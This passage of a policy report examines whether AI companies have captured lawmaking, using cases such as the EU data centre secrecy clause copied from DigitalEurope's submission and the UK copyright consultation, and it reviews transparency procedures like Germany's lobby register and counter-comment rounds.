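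The 88 percent who wanted a licence in all cases didn't get new legislation either. Copyright law stays as it was, as supporters of option 0 had asked. Many creators could accept that, since UK law already requires permission for most commercial training. But the largest developers told the consultation that they train their models outside the UK, usually in the United States, where UK copyright law doesn't apply to the copying. For these models, leaving the law unchanged does little to get creators paid.

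### The government in December 2026

Nandy and Kendall told a Commons committee on 18 March that they wouldn't reform copyright until they were confident that reform would serve both the creative industries and AI growth, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP* (2026). They started new work on digital replicas, labelling AI content and ways for creators to control their work. On 15 May the government confirmed that it had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the law firm Berry Smith's summary of the government's reply to the Lords committee.

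In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at cabinet meetings (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). Intellectual property wasn't mentioned in the appointment, according to the headline of World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026). Nandy stayed, and by November was secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport (Hansard, *Topical Questions*, 2026).

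The Burnham government does not appear to have announced a new preference among the options. In August it answered a petition with more than 10,000 signatures calling for a legal duty to disclose training data (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*). It offered to look at best practice as part of the review of creators' control announced in March. In October the chair of the House of Commons culture committee wrote to ask which minister was now in charge, when that review would come out, and whether a promised taskforce on labelling would still deliver an interim report in the autumn. She wanted answers by 30 October, and it is unclear whether she got them.

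## What counts as capture and how to test for it

British creators accused ministers of siding with technology companies, yet the government dropped the opt-out, which would have suited those companies better than the existing law. It also declined to make developers disclose their training data, although most respondents wanted it to. These facts could mean that the companies failed, or that they got the part they cared about most. Deciding between the two requires a definition of capture and some agreement on what would prove it.

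### Four accounts of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture, arguing that an industry obtains regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money, and uses it to keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". OpenAI's public call for a licensing agency in 2023 could fit this pattern, since a large company can meet the conditions of a licence more easily than a start-up.

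Stigler's account is less useful for companies that want lighter rules or none, the aim of most lobbying on the EU's AI Act. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss covered both kinds of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The intent need not be malicious, since a company that lobbies to remove a duty intends the change even if it sincerely thinks the duty is pointless.

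Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it would have done without the industry's interference. Critics of AI lawmaking rarely say which they mean, and most of their examples fit the weak kind.

The law professor Wendy Wagner described information capture in 2010. US agencies must consider the comments they receive, and nothing limits how much a company can send. A company with many lawyers and engineers can therefore submit so much technical material that officials spend their time on its arguments, while groups with two or three staff can't keep up and stop taking part. This can happen even if the company doesn't lie and every document it sends is useful.

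Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts in 2024 how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the issues and options that officials consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the funding of academic research, and nine the management of information. Fewer mentioned the media or the high status of people in the industry, which can make officials defer to them. These are expert opinions about what companies try to do, and they don't measure whether it works. They suggest that a test based only on lobbying papers will miss many other kinds of influence.

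The experts were mostly worried that capture would leave the country with weak AI regulation or none. Dickinson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory, arguing that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law. He says rules written for one technology are especially prone to capture because a few large companies gain a lot from shaping them, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. But if companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to act, having fewer rules doesn't prevent capture.

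### Persuasion, bribery and shared belief

Suppose a government drops its plan for outside safety tests after meeting Quillmere, the invented AI developer. Quillmere may have shown officials evidence that an outside tester had leaked a model, which the officials then confirmed. If the same evidence from a university would also have changed their minds, Quillmere persuaded them, and the consultation worked as it should.

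If Quillmere paid an official, that would be bribery, a crime for which prosecutors have to prove an exchange. Bribery can lead to capture, but most of the conduct that critics call capture is legal and involves no identifiable exchange.

The official may instead have thought outside tests useless before she met Quillmere, perhaps because she used to work for a developer. Some scholars call this cultural capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it counts as capture only if the industry did something to cause the belief, for example by cultivating officials or funding their training. Otherwise, the government simply appointed someone who agrees with the industry, which voters may dislike for other reasons.

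Information capture can be hard to tell from persuasion. Quillmere may tell officials only true things but leave out the tests that went well. The officials are then sincerely convinced, and to them this feels exactly like persuasion. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they can see both what Quillmere sent and what else it had.

### How critics argue for capture, and how to check

Campaign groups usually argue that the companies had better access than others, that their requests appear in the text, that the text would otherwise have been different, and that the difference harms the public, but any of these claims can be wrong.

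Better access doesn't prove influence. Officials may meet developers often because they need facts from them, and then reject their demands. In the months around the British copyright consultation, officials met the creative industries somewhat more often than AI companies, but that doesn't show that the creative industries captured the government. Minutes and papers would show whether the companies used their meetings to lobby on the text, and whether officials put their claims to anyone who might dispute them. A company can also get what it wants without better access, through an ordinary written response.

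Matching requests to the final text is more persuasive but easy to do badly. Suppose Quillmere makes 40 requests and officials adopt eight, while a patients' group makes ten and officials adopt three. A table of only Quillmere's eight successes would suggest capture, although the patients' group had a higher success rate, 30 percent against 20. A fair comparison would list every side's requests and rate how much each one matters before checking which were adopted. Shared unusual wording is much better evidence of influence than a shared idea, because many people might independently propose a delay but few would write the same sentence.

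Even an exact match doesn't show what officials would have done without the submission. They may have wanted the change already and borrowed a convenient sentence, or a national government may have insisted on it. Useful evidence includes drafts from before and after the lobbying, internal emails, and other departments' comments on the text. If officials wrote down their reasons for the change before the company asked for it, the company probably didn't cause it.

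Harm is the step people disagree about most, because they disagree about what the public interest is. A lighter duty may reduce the public's protection somewhat and save it some money. Carpenter asks critics to state a standard that others could challenge with evidence. For codes, technical standards and the Commission's delegated acts, critics can use the purpose of the law these are supposed to carry out, since elected politicians have already voted for it. For a new law, critics have to defend their own standard.

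### The secrecy clause on data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Under the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, member states must require operators of all but the smallest data centres to publish figures on their energy performance and sustainability, except for information protected by laws on trade secrets and confidentiality. The directive also told the Commission to set up a European database that gives the public totals and averages instead of figures for each site.

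The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 11 December 2023 set out what operators would have to report. By then the Commission had held three workshops, averaging more than 150 participants, and received over a hundred papers. Under the draft, it would publish national and EU totals. The draft did not cover requests for a single site's figures, so the ordinary access law would have applied, and officials refusing a request would have had to show that releasing the figures would do harm.

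On 15 January 2024 the trade association DigitalEurope (2024), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, responded to the draft. It was concerned that competitors and campaign groups could use access requests to get the figures from the Commission's database, so it supplied a new paragraph that would make all the reported information confidential, along with a recital (an introductory passage giving the reasons for a rule). *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), written for the journalism group Investigate Europe, reported that Microsoft proposed the same wording. The evidence came from research by Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems.

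The Commission adopted both passages almost word for word on 14 March 2024. Article 5(5) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) classes the figures as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners" of data centres, exactly as DigitalEurope had written. The Commission limited the paragraph to figures for individual data centres, left out a reference to the sustainability scores calculated from them, and corrected DigitalEurope's error in the directive's number.

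DigitalEurope also asked for things it did not get.

| DigitalEurope's request, January 2024 | Regulation of March 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Keep each site's figures confidential, even from people who make access requests | Adopted almost word for word |
| Add a recital with the reasons for this | Adopted almost word for word |
| Erase the reported figures within two years | Not adopted |
| Stop collecting the floor area of computer rooms | Not adopted |
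| Stop collecting figures on data traffic | Not adopted, though the Commission proposed it in March 2026 |

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and declined to comment further on the record. An official who asked not to be named said that many comments had addressed the subject and that the final text reflected them, "as per usual practice". Microsoft said it supports more transparency about data centres and is taking steps to be more open while protecting confidential business information. DigitalEurope did not reply. Two years later, DigitalEurope (2026) wrote that the EU must strike "a careful balance between transparency and business confidentiality".

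The Commission's answer is partly right. The directive requires only aggregated figures to be public in the database, and the draft followed this. But the draft did not include a policy of refusing every request for other information. The official was right that others had raised the subject too. On the same day as DigitalEurope, the German internet association eco, in its *Position Paper on the Draft Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), asked for a clear legal basis for confidentiality. Its sentence about the risk of "reactive data publication" is nearly the same as one in DigitalEurope's paper, so eco's response is weak evidence of independent support. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA), by contrast, wanted detailed environmental data released.

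The recital gives weak support for the clause. It cites the directive's exception for information that trade secrets law protects, adds that the database must be public in aggregated form, and concludes that officials must keep all the reported figures confidential. But an exception for some information doesn't justify withholding all the figures. The Commission took this reasoning from the lobbyists along with the clause, so the recital doesn't show that officials had thought the question through themselves.

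Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* adds that a delegated act is not supposed to contradict the law it implements, and that this one turns an exception into the rule.

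The clause has had practical effects. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The official said journalists and members of the public had already asked for the data, and that "all these requests have been so far refused", according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom have since cited the EU rules when lobbying Germany to treat such figures as business secrets.

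The clause binds the Commission and national governments, but not the operators. Under Italian rules based on the same directive, Microsoft publishes data on its Italian data centers in the *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* on its website. How much residents can find out therefore depends partly on where they live.

In May 2026, after the story came out, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). They also asked whether the Commission had ever analysed the clause's legality. In replies that SOMO (2026) published in July, officials referred the question of Microsoft's lobbying to the energy department.

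The Commission was already revising the regulation. The draft revision of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), kept the secrecy clause but made an exception for a new public label that would rate each data centre. The final version came out on 21 September, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and it is unclear whether either of them did. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged members of Parliament to object because the secrecy clause remained. It said the law would keep the environmental impact of data centres "completely secret", which is an exaggeration, because the labels will show some of the figures. They won't show all of them, though, and a very large site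 can score well on efficiency and still strain the local grid.

The news organisation Lighthouse Reports took the dispute to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, as it explained in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee can find that the EU has broken the treaty, but it can't strike down the clause.

### Was it capture?

The wording shows that the companies intended their request to reach the text and that it did. Privileged access has little to do with it, since DigitalEurope made the request in a consultation response, which it published on its own website. Journalists did not report the matching wording until two years after the Commission adopted the clause, so even a consultation in which every submission is public needs people to read them.

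It is harder to say what the Commission would have done without the request. DigitalEurope's paper mentions a draft technical report from June 2023 that already recommended keeping figures on stored data, processed data and data traffic private. Officials might therefore have written a secrecy clause anyway, but probably a narrower one. DigitalEurope itself proposed a narrower clause as a fallback, asking the Commission at least to list the figures that should stay private for each site. The Commission instead made every figure reported for an individual site confidential. Other departments' comments on the text between January and March 2024 would show whether anyone inside the Commission had suggested this before the lobbyists did.

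The clause probably harms the public, judged by the directive's purpose of making data centres publish their performance. DigitalEurope was reasonably concerned that rivals might work out a company's hardware from its number of server racks, and that attackers might use traffic figures to choose their targets. These are reasons to withhold particular figures, but the clause also covers annual energy and water use, where the argument for withholding them is much weaker.

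According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission argues internally that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Only 36 percent of eligible data centres have reported so far, even with the promise of secrecy. The share might be lower without that promise, but reporting is a legal duty that governments can enforce.

This is the best-documented case of a company's wording entering EU rules related to AI. It meets most of Carpenter and Moss's conditions, with two reservations. They require an industry to direct regulation repeatedly, and this is one clause, although the Commission kept it in 2026 after hearing objections. Officials may also have been persuaded, but then they could publish their reasons, and so far they have not. If it was capture, it was the weak kind, because the regulation still produces national totals and will soon produce new labels.

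Schmidt and Joyner's other example shows how much the exact wording matters. Microsoft met a Commission official in October 2025 and asked for "capping deadlines" on permits for data centres. In December the Commission proposed deadlines for the authorities that assess large building projects and a 90-day cap on community consultation. But construction firms and energy companies have similar reasons to want faster permits, and the Commission was cutting procedures across many laws, so nobody could tell from the match alone whether Microsoft made a difference.

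### The discrimination clause and UK copyright

Google and Microsoft wanted to make the discrimination clause in the EU's code of practice optional. This is a weaker case of capture, because their legal argument may have convinced the chairs and the final code partly reversed the change. The public still lost something, judged by the AI Act's preamble. Researchers would need the written comments on the second draft and the chairs' notes on them to find out whether the companies caused that loss.

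In the British case, the companies did not get the new exception they wanted, so comparing their requests with the government's decision does not suggest capture. Agenda-setting is a more plausible charge, because ministers met technology companies in the months before announcing the opt-out as their preference. The papers from those meetings are the place to look for evidence.

The decision not to require disclosure is harder to test because the law didn't change, so there is no new text to compare with a company's request. Researchers would have to find a draft duty that officials dropped, then find out what happened just before.

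### Do comments change US rules?

Researchers have studied this question most in the United States, where public dockets let them compare thousands of comments with the rules that followed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which are mixed.

Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, using more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that businesses and other well-funded commenters have more influence on final rules. Campaigns in which thousands of people send the same letter seem to have little effect. This fits a survey in which former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

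Judging influence from an agency's replies to comments is risky. In Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will survive a lawsuit. A company cited throughout an agency's explanation may therefore have lost on most points.

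Other researchers have used software to compare the requests in large numbers of comments with the final rules, and found weak links at best. This could mean that comments matter little, or that the software misses small wording changes that matter a lot to one company. The studies also start when the agency publishes its proposal. A company that has already influenced the proposal has no reason to ask for a change, so its success would look like a lack of influence.

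### What US commenters on AI cite

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied an earlier stage, the evidence that commenters give to regulators. If information capture happens through comments, one would expect companies to supply more technical evidence than anyone else.

The researchers searched federal notices for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model", and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that dealt mainly with AI and had led to some government response. The dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates from mass campaigns, files without readable text and extra attachments. Businesses had sent 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

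An AI model then picked out the sentences that cited a source, along with the source. To check it, the researchers marked up about a hundred comments by hand. The model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations they had marked, and 80 to 82 percent of the citations it reported were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, a second AI model that searched the web, and manual coding where that model's result was uncertain.

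Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal and government sources more often than the companies they represent did, which suggests that companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

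The researchers also found that a little over half of commenters cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

When businesses cited their own research articles, 64 percent were preprints (papers released before peer review), compared with 49 percent for civil society groups and 39 percent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42 percent of all the articles that commenters cited. The researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show that universities do. Universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research they cited, against 16 percent for businesses.

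Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The result counts against a simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm regulators with research that nobody else can match. In these dockets, universities and campaign groups volunteered more research than companies did.

But the study measures citations, while Wagner's theory is about the volume and complexity of information. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed one of a company's main advantages, the ability to send a longer one. A company that describes its own unpublished tests cites nothing, although officials may find that information the hardest to check. The researchers also did not record what each citation was for, so a link to a press release counts as much as a link to a statute.

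The study covers only written comments, so it can't detect influence through meetings, lobbying of Congress or testimony at hearings, where Tran and colleagues think the industry has an enormous advantage. A company with good private access may have little reason to put its best evidence in a public comment. The study also doesn't show what effect the evidence had, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

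DigitalEurope's response on data centres would have scored poorly in this study because it cites hardly any research, but it includes a paragraph that officials could paste into the law.

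## Procedures that guard against capture

Publishing submissions is only part of a defence against capture. Anyone could read DigitalEurope's request for secrecy about data centres before the Commission copied it into EU law, but nobody else had a chance to answer it, and the Commission did not have to say where the wording came from. Four failures recur in AI consultations: the public can't see what a company asked for, the public can't see who is behind a request, some parties get more access to officials than others, and officials change a text without explaining why. Governments already use procedures against each of these, although many come from fields other than AI.

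### The US docket and off-docket contacts

When a US federal agency wants to make a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires it to publish the proposal, accept written comments and explain the final rule. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, and they often will not consider arguments that nobody raised with the agency. Companies that might sue later therefore have reason to put their arguments in the docket, where opponents can read them.

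The Act does not require agencies to record meetings about an ordinary rule. In 1977 a federal appeals court found that the Federal Communications Commission had held many private talks with industry about its rules on pay television. The judges told officials to avoid such talks after a proposed rule was published, and to file a public record of any that took place. Four years later, in a case about coal-fired power stations, the same court refused to impose a general ban on such talks. Each agency's own rules now mostly determine what the public learns about meetings.

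The FCC has some of the strictest rules on lobbying contacts. In most of its rulemakings, a lobbyist who meets an official must file a memo within two business days that names everyone present and summarises the arguments, rather than just listing the subjects discussed. The EU's and Britain's meeting lists give little more than the subjects. The FCC also bars most contacts in the last days before its commissioners vote, when opponents would have no time to reply.

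A 1993 executive order requires the White House office that reviews the most important draft rules to publish a log of its meetings with outsiders. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, used the log to count 5,759 appearances by outsiders between 2001 and 2011, and found that 65 percent represented regulated industries. In 2015 the political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that rules were more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied the office, but not if only public interest groups had. Publishing the log did not make access equal, but it let researchers measure the imbalance.

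A company can keep its views off the docket by talking to officials before the agency publishes a proposal. Agencies can also avoid the docket by issuing guidance instead of binding rules, and much of US federal AI policy consists of guidance, reports and requests for information. An agency that invites comments may not post them all. Tran and colleagues had to file access requests for 146 comments on AI that agencies had not made public.

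The docket also does little to expose hidden authors, because agencies do not verify who sent a comment. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in an FCC proceeding on internet regulation were fake. Broadband companies had secretly funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them.

The main drawback of these procedures is delay. US agencies often need years to finish a major rule, partly because they have to answer comments in enough detail to survive a lawsuit. The EU wrote its code of practice for AI models in about a year, and would have struggled to do so under the American procedure.

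### Filing in two versions

The strongest objection to publishing submissions is that some contain real secrets. EU trade officials face this problem in anti-dumping cases, where they decide whether foreign producers are selling goods in Europe at unfairly low prices. Companies have to give the officials cost and price data that rivals could exploit.

A company can ask the Commission to keep such data confidential if it shows good cause. It must also supply a second version that gives the other parties a reasonable understanding of the substance. Exact figures often become ranges or an index, so that a rise in unit cost from €4.00 to €4.60 appears as a rise from 100 to 115. If the company can't summarise a passage, it has to explain why. If its request for secrecy is unjustified and it won't release even a summary, the Commission may disregard the information.

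Competition cases work similarly. If a company does not mark its secrets and supply a second version without them, the Commission may assume that the document contains none. The company therefore has to identify what is sensitive, which it knows best. When the Commission refused to release X's risk assessment, it complained that officials might have to identify the sensitive parts themselves.

In both kinds of case, the second version goes to the parties and not to the general public. For a consultation on AI law, officials could simply publish it. Quillmere, the invented AI developer, would file its five-part letter like this:

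| Part of the letter | Version for officials | Version for the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cost of €80 million | Exact spending on chips, electricity and staff | The total, with each item's share as a range |
| Prompts that bypass safety limits | The prompts | A statement that the model has an unfixed weakness, and the prompts' release after the repair if that is safe |
| Exemption for smaller models | Full text | Full text, without the unannounced launch |
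| Forecast of 3,000 lost jobs | Full forecast and method | The same, without the planned office closure |
| Named customer | The hospital group's name | "A hospital group" |

A rival could now check whether the €80 million figure is plausible, and an economist could correct the jobs forecast. A journalist could learn what Quillmere wanted without filing an access request.

The obvious way to cheat is to write a summary that contains nothing useful. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's appeals body found that the EU had accepted inadequate summaries from two European producers in a case about Chinese screws and bolts. China had the right to bring that complaint, but nobody has a comparable right in an ordinary consultation. Consultations would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat to disregard badly summarised claims, and officials would have to be willing to carry it out.

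Trade cases show that companies can tolerate the procedure, but they are an imperfect test of how it would work in a consultation, because an exporter that refuses to cooperate risks a higher duty, while an AI developer can decline to respond. The burden on small respondents would be low, since an illustrator with no confidential information would file one version, as she does now.

### Germany's duty to upload position papers

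The EU's lobby register records a company's lobbying budget and the laws it lobbies on, but not its arguments. Germany's federal register has recorded arguments since March 2024, when a reform of the law that governs it, the *Lobbyregistergesetz* (Bundestag, 2021), took effect. Lobbyists must upload the "fundamental" written papers they send to the federal government or the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, mainly those that set out their essential arguments or positions on a specific piece of legislation. The duty covers papers on EU rules as well as German ones, but not papers that officials publish as part of a formal consultation.

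The law also deals with hidden authors. Consultancies must name their clients and state what each one paid, in steps of €50,000. Associations must name any member whose fee is more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of all fees. If Quillmere's membership fees made up 45 percent of the income of Brightyard, the fictional start-up association, Brightyard would have to name Quillmere in the register. Lobbyists must also declare political or government jobs held in the past five years. The Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2026) lists nine lobbyists for Google, one of whom ran the office of a member of the Bundestag until November 2025.

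Google listed the EU code of practice among the rules it was trying to influence. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google sent six papers on the code to German recipients between October 2024 and February 2025. The papers total 130 pages, 102 of them in a single paper to the economy ministry.

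The two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* appears to be the one Google sent to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. Google warned that the draft code risked creating "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It objected to mandatory outside risk assessments, preferred size bands to exact counts of a model's parameters, and wanted the duty to check datasets for copyright problems limited to "reasonable efforts".

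About three weeks later, the chairs replaced "due diligence" with "reasonable efforts" in the third draft. This match is much weaker evidence than DigitalEurope's paragraph, because "reasonable efforts" is common in contracts and others may have asked for it. But anyone can make the comparison without a leak or an access request.

Google also told the German government that "members of civil society" led the code's working groups. In fact, the AI Office had appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to lead them. An official who believed Google might have thought the process was biased against industry. Publishing submissions at least lets others correct such errors.

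In confidential papers sent to other governments, Google and Microsoft explicitly asked to make the discrimination clause optional. Google's two-page German summary doesn't mention discrimination. Google wrote only that the list of risks should consist of those that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself, and few readers would have guessed which risk it had in mind. A duty to publish papers works better if readers can see all of them, but German law can't require the publication of a paper that Google sent to Paris or Madrid.

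### Gaps in the German rules

The most damaging gap is the deadline, which gives lobbyists until the end of the quarter to upload a paper. A paper from 1 April can therefore stay unpublished until 30 June. The register numbers appear to contain the upload date. If so, Google uploaded the two-page summary on 31 March 2025, the last day allowed and 20 days after the third draft came out.

The same thing seems to have happened with the EU's digital omnibus packages, which included the changes to the AI Act. Google sent German ministries papers on the packages on 1 April and 1 May 2026, while the EU was still negotiating the AI part. Their register numbers suggest they were registered on 30 June, two weeks after the European Parliament voted on 16 June. The papers may have concerned data protection instead of AI, but a critic who wanted to answer them on AI would have been too late. A filing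 deadline of a few days, like the FCC's, would fix this with little extra work, since the sender already has the file.

The law's scope leaves other gaps. The duty covers papers but not conversations. Within the government, it covers only contacts with heads of unit and more senior officials, so a paper that goes only to a more junior official drafting the text may not be covered. Lobbyists don't have to register their work on the government's expert bodies, or contacts in which they answer a direct, individual request from the government for information, data or expertise. On this wording, a ministry could keep a company's views off the register by asking for them. The register names the ministry that received a paper but not the person, which makes it harder to find out who used it.

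Germany's lobbying rules set a maximum fine of €50,000 for deliberate breaches and €20,000 for careless ones. Google reported spending about €1.3 million on lobbying in Germany in 2025, so the higher fine would be about 4 percent of that. LobbyControl's *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) criticised the lack of effective control over the rules.

Early results suggest that publication is practical. Heyer, Meyer zu Heringdorf and colleagues (2025) report in *Bericht der registerführenden Stelle nach § 9 Absatz 1 des Lobbyregistergesetzes*, the official account of how the register works, that it held 7,364 papers on 1 January 2025, nearly all uploaded by active lobbyists. Only 1,413 of the 5,973 active lobbyists had uploaded any. This is not necessarily evasion, since many small organisations may send no papers or send them only to formal consultations. Lobbyists have to remove trade secrets and personal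 data themselves. The register's staff had to take down only one paper after a complaint that it violated someone's rights.

The same officials concede that the register is a considerable burden. About 3,000 of the registered lobbyists are volunteers or spend less than €10,000 a year on lobbying. Some organisations told the register's staff that the duty had also helped them by letting them see what their opponents were doing.

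The best evidence that the papers are useful comes from finance. In April 2025 a lobbying agency emailed the finance ministry on behalf of a group of tax advice firms with a private equity investor. The group feared the government would tighten the ban on such investors. Finanzwende's *Dauerbeschallung in Überzahl* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, found the emails in the register. They were there before the ministry published its draft in August and invited associations to comment, so opponents had an early warning. But the investors kept lobbying, and in November the trade press reported that the government had shelved the tighter ban for the time being. In another case, on insurance for borrowers, Finanzwende says publication helped critics rebut the industry's claims, and the industry lost.

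Heyer and colleagues accept that transparency alone can't remove imbalances between lobbyists. Finanzwende agrees, and wants higher fines and a requirement that ministers and senior officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, as commissioners in Brussels already must.

### Counter-comments

Publishing a submission helps officials more if others have time to answer it. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) publishes a consultation paper, usually collects comments for about four weeks and posts them on its website. It then takes counter-comments, in which anyone can respond to what others wrote, for about two more weeks. It normally holds an open discussion before deciding. TRAI used this procedure for a consultation on AI and big data in telecoms, which it opened in August 2022 and followed with recommendations in July 2023. The US Federal Communications Commission has a similar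 stage called reply comments.

Counter-comments give rivals, customers and academics time to correct one-sided claims before a decision is made. The Internet Freedom Foundation wanted them for India's AI governance report.

A second round of comments could have exposed the problem with the data centre clause. The Commission adopted the regulation two months after DigitalEurope proposed the clause, and two weeks would have been enough for counter-comments. A group that wanted open environmental data could have pointed out that the clause would block access requests for every site, although somebody would still have had to notice it.

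Companies can evade the procedure by saving their best arguments for the final round, when nobody can reply. Regulators can respond by ignoring new claims at that stage. Large companies also have more staff to write a second paper, so the extra round may help them most unless officials keep it short and limit it to points others have raised.

TRAI's record suggests that an open procedure can withstand pressure. In 2015 Facebook urged its Indian users to send TRAI a template message in support of its free but limited internet service. TRAI, which had asked specific questions and wanted reasoned answers, complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016 it banned the kind of pricing the service relied on. The ban doesn't prove that the counter-comments decided the outcome, since opponents of the service had also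 organised a huge campaign.

TRAI has been careless with privacy, as the IT ministry was with its 2018 compilation. In an earlier consultation on internet regulation, it published the email addresses of about a million people along with their comments.

The law that created TRAI also gives it a stronger duty to be transparent than Indian ministries have. In 2016 the Supreme Court struck down its regulation on compensation for dropped calls, partly because TRAI had not been transparent enough. The judges urged Parliament to consider a general law on rulemaking like the American one. India still relies on its non-binding 2014 policy for ministries.

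### Naming the submission behind each change

A legislative footprint is a published record of who influenced a law and how. Germany introduced one for government bills on 1 June 2024. Ministries must name "essential" contributions by lobbyists in the explanation that accompanies a bill, and should state what changed as a result, according to *Reform der jetzigen Regelungen zum Lobby-Fußabdruck* (2026). That source is the Lobbyregister's record of lobbying by the group behind abgeordnetenwatch, a website where citizens can question members of parliament. The group considers the rule inadequate.

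LobbyControl had argued during the register's reform that a footprint was also needed. The register can show that Google asked for "reasonable efforts", but only the drafters can say whether they adopted the phrase because of Google.

In practice, ministries have disclosed little. Three campaigners, Lange, Siever and Loeckel (2026), reviewed the footprints in a sample of bills. Their *Zusammenstellung “Exekutiver Fußabdruck”* presents three good examples and several partly satisfactory ones. They write that even the best do not meet all their requirements, and that the bills presented are among the few they examined whose footprint contains more than a general statement. They want parliament to put the rule into law and to abolish or at least reform the "essential" threshold.

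The threshold makes the rule easy to avoid, because the official who took a company's advice also decides whether it was essential, and saying that it was could invite criticism. She may also sincerely believe that she would have written the clause anyway. The Commission said much the same about the data centre clause. A stricter rule would replace this judgement with a record of which submissions proposed the change, whether the final wording came from one of them, and what officials wrote in favour of it at the time.

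A usable entry for the data centre regulation would have been short. It would have stated that the Commission added Article 5(5) after the public feedback, that the wording came from DigitalEurope, and why officials rejected a narrower list of confidential figures. If they had not considered a narrower list, a blank in that part of the entry would have shown this.

The EU and the United States have procedures that partly record who influenced a law or rule. Since 2023, members of the European Parliament who lead work on a law have had to list the outsiders who gave them input, but they don't have to link anyone to a particular clause. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires agencies to identify the changes they made to a draft rule during the White House review, and which of these the reviewers suggested. Congress's auditors have found that agencies don't always document this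 properly. Agencies also only have to attribute a suggestion to the White House, even if a company gave it the idea.

Legislative footprints take officials time to compile, particularly in a negotiation where dozens of people edit the same article. They can also encourage officials to write their reasons after the decision, in anticipation of a lawsuit, as US agencies seem to do when they cite comments they reject. A note written when the text is changed is therefore more useful than a polished explanation written a month later.

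### Balance and declared interests in expert groups

Under general rules in place since 2016, the Commission must normally select members of its expert groups through a public call and aim for a balanced membership. It publishes the members' names, agendas and minutes in an online register, with exceptions for sensitive material. Individuals who sit in a personal capacity must act independently and declare their interests. Organisations represent their own or their members' interests and must join the EU's lobby register.

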